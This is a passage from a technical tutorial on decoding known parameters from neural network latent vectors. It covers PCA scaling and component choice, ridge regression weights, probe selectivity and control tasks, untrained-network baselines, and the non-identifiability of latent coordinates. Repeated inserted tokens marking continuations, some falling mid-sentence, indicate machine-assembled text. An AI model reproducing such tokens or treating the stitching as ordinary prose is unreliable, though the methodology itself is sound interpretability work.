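Without scaling, an analyst who follows the common rule of keeping 95% of the variance would keep only the brightness and conclude that the model contains no information about following distance. Even a 99.9% rule would discard the third component, and without that component R² drops from 1 to 0.81.

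This mistake can happen even when the reconstruction error is small. With one component, the error is only 4.01 out of 104.01, but the reconstructed z2 is the same for every driver. Because the model's action depends only on z2, the model would follow at the same distance whichever driver it was imitating.

### Whether to scale the coordinates

Scaling works well here because z2 and z3 both depend on θ and have a correlation of 0.9. Once they have equal variance, the first component is their average. It accounts for 1.9 of the 3 units of variance and predicts θ with an R² of 0.95.

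Jolliffe and Cadima describe scaling as common practice for variables in different units, since switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a variance by 10,000 and can change every principal component. A latent vector's coordinates have no units, so this reason for scaling doesn't apply directly. Their relative sizes come from training and may or may not be meaningful.

Scaling can also mislead, because the first component then tends to capture whatever many coordinates have in common instead of the coordinates with large variance. If the driving model stored brightness in ten coordinates instead of one, the first scaled component would be brightness, with a variance of 10 against 1.9 for the average of z2 and z3. Scaling also gives a coordinate that hardly varies, perhaps because its unit is nearly inactive, as much weight as any other.

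The result of scaling also depends on the axes, which training leaves largely arbitrary. Suppose the encoder rotates its first two coordinates by 45 degrees and stores (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2, and the rest of the model undoes the rotation. Both new coordinates have a variance of 52 and consist mostly of brightness. After scaling, the first component is pure brightness again and its R² for θ drops from 0.95 to 0. Without scaling, a rotation changes neither the eigenvalues nor the scores. It seems sensible to try PCA with and without scaling and compare the forward maps on held-out cases.

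### Choosing how many components to keep

Statisticians argued about dropping low-variance components long before principal component analysis was used to reduce latent vectors. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) objected to the textbook rule of keeping the components with large variance and rejecting the rest. Mosteller and Tukey had defended the rule in their 1977 textbook on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean".

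Jolliffe's clearest counterexample is predicting the height of the cloud base. This height depends on humidity, and one measure of humidity is the difference between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, which included sea temperature as a third variable, the last principal component was roughly this difference. It accounted for only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud-base height.

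Jolliffe found three more cases in published work. In one, from chemical engineering, a component with 0.06% of the variance was among the important predictors. In another, on the start of the Indian monsoon, the most useful of ten components were the eighth, the second and the tenth, in that order. The third, from economics, required two components with 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance. Jolliffe chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they can't show how often it arises. In two older and better-known examples, the original analyses found only high-variance components important, although a later analysis of one of them contradicted this.

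A reasonable argument for the rule is that small components are often mostly noise. This is more plausible for thermometer readings than for a latent vector, which a computer calculates from its input. A coordinate with a tiny variance can still hold exact information, as z3 does. That information can be lost in storage, however. For example, saving the driving model's vectors as whole numbers would turn z3 into 0 for almost every driver.

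The number of components should depend on how they will be used. If the aim is to approximate the latent vector, the right measure is the share of variance the components explain. Any cut-off is subjective, but Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common choice. If the aim is to predict a parameter, the analyst should fit the forward map with different numbers of components and compare R² on held-out cases.

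Stopping as soon as R² levels off is risky. In the scaled driving example, R² is 0.95 with one or two components and rises to 1 with three. The analyst should try every number of components or use ridge regression, which keeps all the components but shrinks the weights of those with little variance.

### Why networks give important information little variance

The driving model is invented, and the variances of its coordinates were chosen to suit the example. But trained networks also give very different amounts of variance to information that is equally necessary for their task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy question was whether one particular number was 1, and the hard one was whether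 the sum of four other numbers was odd. After training, the network answered both perfectly on new lists, and its final layer computed both answers in the same way, as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that hidden layer and the hard answer for only about 5%. These figures are shares of the vector's variance, so they differ from the R² of a forward map. In the driving model, θ accounts for about 3% of the latent vector's variance, yet a map from the whole vector predicts θ perfectly.

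When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and the hard answer made no visible difference. They then ran the network with only its top components. Two were enough for it to answer the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy questions, the hard answer moved to even later components. t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together, did somewhat better with one easy question but also obscured the hard answer when there were several.

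The gap is partly due to the order of learning. The network learned the easy question almost at once, and training it on the hard one first narrowed the gap. The gap also arises because a network can compute a complicated answer in several ways. For example, it can determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate results, so the variance spreads over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard question first and also counted every pattern of that question's inputs, the gap disappeared.

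An analyst can't correct for this by assuming that simple information always has the most variance. In one experiment with images of single objects, networks with residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged) gave more variance to shape than to colour, although they learned colour faster. In another experiment with three objects per image, the same type of network gave more variance to colour and texture.

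Giving every direction equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the small network has only two outputs, so all but two directions in its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its answers. They recommend starting with a thorough description of what the model does. In the driving example, an analyst who had first noticed that the model's following distance varies between drivers would know that a set of components was missing something if it predicted none of that variation.

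### Two recent plots of latent vectors

Plots of the first two components need the same caution. In *An Explainable Physics-Informed Neural Frequency-Response Framework for Shunt-Parameter Identification*, the vibration damper study, resistance and inductance change along the same curve because of the choice of test circuits. The six circuits range from 8 ohms and 0.032 henries to 60 ohms and 0.3 henries, and inductance rises every time resistance does. Their correlation is 0.98, so resistance alone would predict inductance with an R² of about 0.96.

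The network may still store the two quantities separately. In data like these, anything that distinguished resistance from inductance would vary very little and would probably fall outside the first two components. The study's proposed remedy is to add circuits that vary one quantity while the other stays fixed, and no reduction method can make up for the lack of such circuits.

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) applies PCA to a much longer vector. Its world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, covers eight types of four-legged robot. The model's latent vector has 3,072 numbers, made up of a memory of what has happened so far and a state that the model infers from the latest observation. The study collected 4,096 vectors per robot, or 32,768 in total.

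The first two components hold only 7.9% of the variance, though two of 3,072 directions would hold under 0.1% if the variance were spread equally. The robots still form visible groups when plotted on these two components. Three versions of ANYmal overlap, four smaller or lighter robots form a continuous band, and the large Unitree B2 is on its own. Within each group, the robot's speed changes smoothly from one side to the other.

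The grouping by robot is unsurprising, however. At every time step, the model receives a description of the robot's body, including its limb lengths and mass, and this description feeds directly into the memory. The smooth change in speed is also unsurprising, since speed is among the observations.

The study also plots the two parts of the vector separately. The memory forms groups by robot, but the inferred state forms a single cloud. Differences between robots account for 9.8% of the variance in the inferred state. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well separated the groups are, is 0.033. The study concludes that the inferred state contains negligible information about the robot's body.

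That conclusion treats variance as a measure of information. In the driving model, θ is perfectly decodable although it accounts for only 3% of the variance, so 9.8% could be enough to identify a robot. A silhouette score near zero doesn't rule this out, because it depends on distances in the whole space, which differences in speed and posture can dominate. A forward map from the inferred state to the robot's identity would test the claim directly.

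Testing forward maps to the body measurements would be harder with only eight robots. A linear map from seven components has eight adjustable numbers, so it can generally fit any eight values, one per robot, from the robots' average vectors, even values as meaningless as the robots' positions in alphabetical order. Having thousands of vectors per robot doesn't help. The analyst would have to fit the map on some robots and test it on others.

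### Patterns that PCA produces by itself

PCA can also produce orderly patterns from data with no interesting structure. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA produces wave-like components when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when they have the same shape but start at different times, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

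Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the mathematics for a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a random step. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, but the result applies to any such sequence. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of variance in component k is

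6/(π²k²)

The first component explains about 61% of the variance, the second about 15%, and the first twelve together about 95%. Every step was random, but an analyst might easily take such a steep decline as evidence that a few factors control the system.

At step t of n, the score on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, the walk traces a parabola on a plot of the first two components. A smooth curve on such a plot is weak evidence of anything about the model. In the damper study, the informative part is how the colours change along the curve, but even those changes may occur only because similar circuits give the network similar inputs.

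The same effect can produce a high R². Suppose an analyst records a robot's latent vector throughout one long run while the battery drains at a steady rate. Even if the vectors were a random walk, the first component would predict the battery level with an R² of about 0.99, because it would trace half a cosine wave, which is very close to a straight line. Holding out whole runs would expose the error, but holding out random moments from the run would not, since the fitted data would include the moments just before and after them.

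### Reducing with the parameters in view

If the aim is to predict known parameters, using them in the reduction can be better. Partial least squares chooses directions by their covariance with the parameter. Wold, Ruhe and colleagues (1984), in *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression*, present it as a way to handle strongly correlated predictors. The analyst weights each coordinate by its covariance with the parameter, adds the results to get a score, and fits the parameter to that score. The next round repeats these steps on what the fit left unexplained. Wold and colleagues choose the number of rounds by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

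In the driving model, the covariances of z1, z2 and z3 with θ are 0, 1.8 and 0.1, so brightness gets no weight. Without any scaling, one direction gives an R² of 0.81 and two give 1, whereas PCA needed two and three components to reach these values. The first direction is still mostly the noisy z2, even though z3 is an exact copy of θ, because covariance depends on a coordinate's size as well as its correlation with the parameter.

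Canonical correlation analysis removes the dependence on size. It finds the weighted sum of the latent coordinates and the weighted sum of the parameters that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With a single parameter, it amounts to ordinary linear regression, and in the driving model it would select z3. It is more useful with several related parameters. For the damper, it could find the combination of resistance and inductance that the latent vector predicts best. Applying an invertible linear map to the latent vector, such as a rotation or rescaling, does not change the correlations.

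Canonical correlation needs many cases. When the latent vector has as many coordinates as there are cases, the method can usually find a perfect correlation with anything, including shuffled parameters. Analysts often run PCA first to prevent this, but PCA may discard the relevant direction. Partial least squares is usually safer for a long vector and few cases because it favours directions with substantial variance, which makes it less sensitive to chance. It can still overfit, and a plot of its scores may look well organised by a parameter simply because the method selected directions to produce that pattern. The analyst should therefore choose the directions using one set of cases and plot another.

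PCA is still the better choice when the parameters are unknown for most cases, or when the analyst wants to use one reduction for many parameters. It is also better for recovering the latent vector itself, since directions chosen to predict θ may leave out most of what the vector contains. In the driving model, the two partial least squares directions predict the preferred gap perfectly but omit brightness, which accounts for 96% of the variance.

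## Fitting the map from latent vector to parameters

Once the analyst has target values and, if necessary, a shorter vector, they usually fit the forward map as a linear regression. It multiplies each latent coordinate or PCA score by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. The weights are easy to misread because a different penalty or a rescaled coordinate can change them greatly while the predictions stay much the same.

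### Least squares, ridge regression and held-out R²

Take n cases, and subtract the averages from both the latent vectors and the parameter values. Let Z be the table with one centred latent vector per row, and y the list of centred parameter values. Least squares chooses the weights w that minimise the total squared error ‖y − Zw‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy

Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖², so large weights cost extra. Its solution is

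w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty. When the vector has more coordinates than there are cases, ZᵀZ has no inverse and many sets of weights fit equally well. Ridge regression has exactly one solution for any positive λ.

The score on held-out cases is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for case i, ȳ is the average of the held-out values, and both sums run over the held-out cases only. On the cases used for fitting, least squares never scores below 0, and extra coordinates never lower its score. On held-out cases, a bad map can do worse than the average and score below 0. The analyst should choose λ by cross-validation within the fitting cases, since choosing it on the held-out cases would inflate the final score.

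In the driving example, θ is the preferred gap, z2 is a noisy version of it that the model uses, and z3 is a small exact copy that the model does not use. The table shows the weights fitted on enough drivers to make sampling noise negligible. The weight on z1, the brightness, is always 0.

| λ/n | Weight on z2 | Weight on z3 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 9.50 | 0.9995 |
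| 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

Least squares gives the exact relation, θ = 10·z3. With λ/n = 1, the map depends mostly on z2 and hardly at all on z3. Its R² is slightly below the 0.81 that z2 alone can give, because the penalty also pulls every prediction towards the average. An analyst who went by R² would therefore choose the least-squares map, which uses only z3, the coordinate that the model does not use.

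### The weight on each principal component

Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain such differences by working out the weight on one principal component at a time. The scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the squared error splits into a separate problem for each component. If cᵢ is the score of case i on one component, the weight w on that component minimises

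Σ(yᵢ − w·cᵢ)² + λw²

The derivative is zero when w(Σcᵢ² + λ) = Σcᵢyᵢ. Dividing both sides by n gives

w = covariance with the parameter / (variance + λ/n)

Ridge regression with λ = 0 is least squares. For larger λ, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares weight by variance/(variance + λ/n), where the variance is that of the corresponding component. This factor is close to 1 for components with large variance and close to 0 for those with small variance.

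In the driving example, the second component (mostly z2) has a variance of 4.008 and a covariance of 1.80 with θ, so its weight is 0.45 under least squares and 0.36 when λ/n = 1. The third component (mostly z3) has a variance of 0.0019 and a covariance of 0.019 with θ, so its weight falls from about 10 to 0.019.

Dividing by the variance is correct when the covariance is real, as it is for z3. But a component with no real relation to the parameter will still have a small covariance with it in any finite sample. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues give its typical size as σ_c·σ_y/√n, where σ_c and σ_y are the standard deviations of the score and the parameter. Dividing by the variance σ_c² gives a typical least-squares weight of

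σ_y / (σ_c·√n)

which grows without limit as the component gets fainter. If the other components already predict part of the parameter, σ_y should be the standard deviation of what they leave unexplained.

For example, suppose the driving model had a fourth coordinate that was pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the analyst had only 100 drivers and gap estimates whose errors have variance 2/3. Even a perfect map leaves those errors unexplained, and their standard deviation is 0.82. The typical weight on the noise is then 0.82/(0.001 × 10) = 82, eight times the correct weight on z3. A penalty of λ/n = 0.0001 cuts it to about 0.8 and leaves the weight on z3 near 9.5. The penalty works because it is much larger than the variance of the noise and much smaller than that of the third component. If the two variances were equal, no penalty could suppress the noise and keep the useful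 component.

The large weight does little harm to predictions. It contributes about 0.08 to a typical prediction (the weight times the coordinate's standard deviation), the same as a useless coordinate with a large variance would. The weight does more harm if someone treats the weights as the direction in latent space that represents the preferred gap, because that direction would be mostly noise. Intervening along such a direction can leave a model's output unchanged.

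Thousands of useless components also make predictions worse. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 names to predict people's birth years from 4,096-number activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. They scaled the birth years to a variance of 1, so R² is roughly 1 minus the mean squared error. A least-squares map fitted to 80% of the names had an error of 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest, so R² fell from about 0.95 to 0.62. With a ridge map, R² fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

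As λ grows very large, the ridge regression weights become proportional to the components' covariances with the parameter. The weight vector then points along the first direction of partial least squares, and a component that has no covariance with the parameter gets no weight, however large its variance.

### Regression on PCA scores

In *PCA-Based Interpretable Knowledge Representation and Analysis of Geometric Design Parameters*, Köhler and Breuß (2026) recover design parameters such as width and height from the PCA scores of computer-designed shapes. Each shape is a cloud of 200 points in three dimensions, or 600 numbers. The PCA scores take the place of a latent vector.

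The formula assumes that the parameters combine in the same way as the shapes. Let X hold the centred shapes as columns, P the centred parameters, V the principal components and C the scores.

1. Write the shapes as combinations of the components, X = VC, and assume that the parameters use the same scores, P = HC, with an unknown matrix H.
2. Compute the scores. The components are perpendicular and have length 1, so C = VᵀX.
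3. Solve for H, which gives H = PXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹V.
4. For a new shape x, estimate the parameters as p = p̄ + HVᵀ(x − x̄), where x̄ and p̄ are the averages.

This is ordinary least squares on the scores. Substituting X = VC into step 3 gives H = PCᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹. The scores are uncorrelated, so CCᵀ is diagonal. Each entry of H is therefore the covariance between one parameter and one score, divided by that score's variance. Köhler and Breuß also show that an extended PCA, which appends the parameters to each shape vector, gives the same estimates.

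The map was fitted to 1,800 examples of each type of shape and tested on 200 more. For rectangles, cuboids and helices with a fixed number of turns, with dimensions between 0 and 10, the mean errors were between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹¹. For helices with a varying number of turns, fan blades and tubes, the mean errors were on the order of 10 to 100.

Köhler and Breuß relate the failures to centring, because a rectangle minus the average rectangle is still a rectangle, but a fan blade minus the average fan blade no longer looks like one. A more direct explanation is that the points don't always move in proportion to the parameters. Doubling a rectangle's width doubles the horizontal coordinate of every point. In a helix, the number of turns appears inside a sine and a cosine, so no weighted sum of coordinates recovers it for all values. In addition, four components account for 95% of the fan blade's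 variance, and a linear map can't determine twelve independent parameters from four scores.

Using 200 components instead of two or three made the estimates for the simple shapes slightly worse. The later components of these shapes have almost no variance apart from rounding error, and least squares divides by that variance. For the complicated shapes, using more components usually helped.

### Nonlinear maps

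A latent vector can fully determine a parameter even when no linear map can recover it. For example, if the vector stores a robot's heading as the sine and cosine of an angle, a weighted sum of the two can't return the angle over the full circle, but a small neural network can.

Sometimes a nonlinear map fits better than a linear one because the parameter was poorly chosen, and expressing the parameter differently makes a linear map sufficient. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear map classified each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, and a nonlinear map reached 89%. When the categories were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear map reached 99%.

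A more powerful map may compute the parameter instead of finding it in the vector. Suppose a driving model's vector contains the distance to the car ahead and the speed. A flexible map can learn to divide the distance by the speed and predict the time gap almost perfectly, even if the driving model never performs that division. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently flexible map with enough data can learn any task from a vector that preserves all of the model's input. The map's success would then be no evidence of how the model organises the information.

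This is a reason to start with a linear map and to ask for more evidence when only a nonlinear one succeeds. In an extreme case, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on the activations of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, and an attention probe, which learns how to weight different positions in the text, was right 88% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, no better than chance, and the paper concludes that the successful probe was reading the answer from the activations rather than working it out. But random labels contain nothing that carries over to new questions, so a probe capable of working out the answer would also score at chance when trained on them.

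### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a map can memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, and fitted maps from these vectors to parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The same words appear in the fitting and test sentences, so a map can succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

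| Map | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the meaningless one. Reducing it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Weight penalties and smaller training sets could also improve selectivity, but dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, did not do so reliably. Linear maps were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

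A good control task assigns random labels to something that appears in both the training and test data. For drivers, the analyst could give each person a random "preferred gap", fit the map on some of their trips and test it on others. A high R² would mean that the map can identify individual drivers from their latent vectors and reproduce the values assigned to them. Testing on new drivers would prevent this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning help the model to solve a task, and states from earlier positions help more often. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, so they had learned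 more than position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high control score need not count against a map, because the vector contains the word's identity and a capable map should be able to use it to predict the random labels. Control tasks assume that those labels are unrelated to the vector. The paper's probe reached 74% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a map by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A map that needs many cases or a complicated rule gets a worse score even if it is eventually accurate, and the analyst doesn't have to tune the map's size for a sensible comparison.

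High selectivity is weaker evidence that the vector encodes the property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests, because the control task detects a map that memorises but not one that computes the property itself. The map that divides distance by speed would be highly selective, because it would predict real time gaps well and random ones badly.

### Untrained networks and simple inputs

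Another comparison fits the same map to the latent vectors of an untrained network with the same design and inputs but random weights. If the score barely changes, training did not make the parameter recoverable. This happens surprisingly often, because a wide layer with random weights scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it.

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, applied this test to SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules one reaction at a time. Linear maps from the network's 256-number vectors for 32,054 molecules predicted properties such as size and polarity well. Maps from an untrained copy's vectors did essentially as well on every property, and the scores for drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, differed by only 0.005. The researchers concluded that the maps mostly relied on the description of atoms and bonds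 that the network receives as input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends making this a formal statistical test. The analyst compares the trained network's score with the scores of many randomised versions to measure how unusual it is. The paper also suggests milder comparisons, such as randomising only some layers or using a partly trained network. Another suggestion is to rotate the latent vectors at random, but this would not change a linear map's score, so it can test only claims about individual coordinates.

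Garg's alternative is to fit a map to simple features of the input and treat its R² as a floor. The ceiling is the best R² that any map could reach from the full input. The result to report is the share of the distance between them:

share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The target was a measure of how precisely a gene's activity can be estimated, and the floor came from how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced. The R² was 0.81 and the floor 0.60 in one dataset, while in another the R² was 0.57 and the floor 0.13, but the shares were nearly equal, at 57% and 52%. The result depends on what counts as a simple feature, so Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the scores.

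### Tests outside the training range

A map that captures a general relation should still work for values it was not fitted on. In the driving example, an analyst could fit the map to drivers with θ below 1 and test it on the rest. The rule θ = 10·z3 would pass this test, but a table of the average θ for each region of latent space would fail because it has no entries for regions outside the fitting data.

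R² needs careful interpretation here because it compares the errors with the variance of the test cases. Among drivers with θ between 1 and 2, the variance of θ is only 0.07. The best linear map from z2 has an R² of 0.81 over all drivers but about −2.1 on this group, even though its fitting data included such drivers. A fair comparison tests two maps on the same group, one fitted with such drivers and one without.

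A lower score under new conditions may also mean that the inputs have become less informative. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies of one effect. Each network had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies, and a map from its latent vector predicted this variation with an R² of 0.64. When the studies had relatively more sampling error, the R² fell to 0.34. In this artificial setting, Garg could calculate exactly the highest R² the inputs allowed, which had also fallen, from 0.76 to 0.40. The vector contained about 85% of the available information in both cases.

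### Place and time in language models

The best-known regression of this kind is by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through Llama-2 models, recorded the activations at the last word fragment of each name or headline, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude or a date, choosing λ by cross-validation. The table shows the held-out R² for the smallest and largest models (7 and 70 billion parameters) at 60% of their depth. The nonlinear map is a network with 256 hidden units. The last column shows the R² of a baseline that Garg added in 2026, which uses only the spelling of the name, as counts of short letter sequences.

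| Names | Number | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B | Spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.16 |
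| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

Gurnee and Tegmark took the small difference between linear and nonlinear maps as strong evidence that place and time are stored linearly. Comparison with the spelling floor supports their conclusion for world places, where the activations recover at least 70% of what spelling leaves unexplained. For New York City, the comparison leaves little support for it, because names often include a borough or a street number and the 70B model's score is within the floor's margin of error.

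The most serious objection to their result, which they raised themselves, is that the model might store only which country each place is in. A linear map could then give each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, and the map of the world would be in the regression weights, not in the model. To test this, they fitted the map with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

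For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for world places when their country was left out, and from 0.262 to 0.433 for New York City places when their borough was left out. The map tended to put left-out countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned geography and that the map memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into ours.

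In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79 for coordinates, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The language model was much more precise, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448.

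Barenholtz also calculated that guessing the average position of a place's country gives an R² of about 0.96, so a model that stores nothing finer than countries could still score 0.9. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the R² was negative for every kind of vector. But after Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, a new map fitted to what remained still ordered places within countries fairly well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2 does seem to hold some finer geography, but the reported R² mostly reflects countries.

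Other work studies scenes described in the text rather than facts about the world. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) uses linear maps to decode the positions of objects, then changes the activations to test whether the models use this position information.

### Why coordinates have no fixed meaning

A forward map is necessary because training does not settle what each coordinate means. A Gaussian latent vector, for instance, has the same distribution after any rotation. Choosing a distribution without this symmetry does not fix the axes either. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any latent vector with two or more independent coordinates and a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions mix all the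 coordinates and leave the distribution unchanged.

One way to build such a function is to convert each coordinate to a Gaussian one, rotate, and convert back. For example, suppose two independent coordinates, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, have values 0.5 and 0.9. These correspond to Gaussian values of 0 and 1.28. A 45-degree rotation turns them into −0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.18 and 0.82. If the second original coordinate rises to 0.95, the new values become 0.12 and 0.88, so changing one original coordinate changes both new ones. The new coordinates are still independent and evenly spread, and a decoder that first reverses these steps produces the same data.

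Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to give each coordinate a separate meaning. The random starting weights and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem applies to arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that favours one solution, but someone has to build an assumption about that structure into the method.

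Knowing which coordinates belong together helps only partly. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, considers hidden causes that fall into separate blocks, each with its own measurements. For example, one group of sensors might respond only to friction and another only to payload. Suppose each block of measurements determines its hidden cause exactly. McCormick proves that any two descriptions that fit this structure differ only by an invertible change within each block and possibly by the order of the blocks. Friction and payload can no longer mix, but the friction block could still contain friction, its cube or its logarithm. McCormick also shows that this ambiguity remains when the measurements are noisy, provided the noise is independent between blocks. Even unlimited data would not remove it, because the competing descriptions predict exactly the same measurements.

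### What labels fix

Labelled cases remove this ambiguity for the parameter they describe. With enough pairs of latent vectors and known friction values, an analyst can tell whether a coordinate holds friction or its logarithm, and in what unit. If an invertible matrix A changes every latent vector z to Az, the least-squares weights change from w to (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and the predictions stay the same.

Rotating the latent vector doesn't affect how well ridge regression fits, but stretching it can. If z3 in the driving model were 10θ instead of 0.1θ, the car would behave the same, because the action doesn't depend on z3. But with λ/n = 1, the ridge map's R² would rise from 0.78 to 0.9998. No linear map can fully compensate for a nonlinear change. If z3 were θ³ and the rest of the vector had no trace of θ, the best linear map would have an R² of 0.6, although a cube root would recover θ perfectly. A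 linear map's R² therefore depends on how the model stores a parameter as well as on whether it does.

Labels for one parameter don't explain the rest of the vector. Knowing every driver's preferred gap, for example, doesn't help identify z1 as brightness. Labels also can't show which duplicate coordinates the model uses. If a fourth coordinate held 0.05θ, then 10·z3, 20·z4 and their average would all predict the gap perfectly. McCormick's suggestions for narrowing down the possibilities include interventions and data from new environments, where descriptions that agree on the original data may make different predictions.

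The fitted map is also valid only for the model that produced the latent vectors. A second training run may produce a rotated or stretched version of the same vector, and the map's old weights would then give wrong predictions without warning. After each retraining, the analyst has to recompute the latent vectors and refit the map, but can reuse the same labelled cases.

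## Reconstructing the latent vector from the parameters

An engineer who wants the driving model to imitate someone with a particular following gap needs an inverse map that converts the gap into a latent vector for the model. One way to get such a vector is to run the forward map backwards, but in the driving example the resulting vector has no effect on the car, even though it decodes to exactly the right gap.

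### Many latent vectors share the same parameters

The least-squares forward map in the driving example is θ = 10·z3, so changing z1 or z2 never changes the predicted gap. The vectors (0, 0, 0.1), (0, 1.8, 0.1) and (−25, 3, 0.1) all give θ = 1, but the model's actions for them are 0, 0.9 and 1.5.

The null space of a linear map is the set of changes to the latent vector that leave the predicted parameters unchanged. If W is the weight matrix, with one row per parameter, these are the vectors v with Wv = 0. A map from d coordinates to p parameters has a null space of at least d − p dimensions. The vibration damper has 64 latent coordinates and two parameters, so its latent vector can move in at least 62 independent directions without changing the predicted resistance or inductance. Nonlinear maps lose information too, but the latent vectors with equal predictions generally lie on curved surfaces.

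Some of these vectors are more plausible than others. Among drivers with θ = 1, z2 averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.87. The encoder may occasionally produce a z2 of 0 for such a driver, but practically never a z2 of −20. Only some inverse maps account for how common each vector is.

### The pseudoinverse of the forward map

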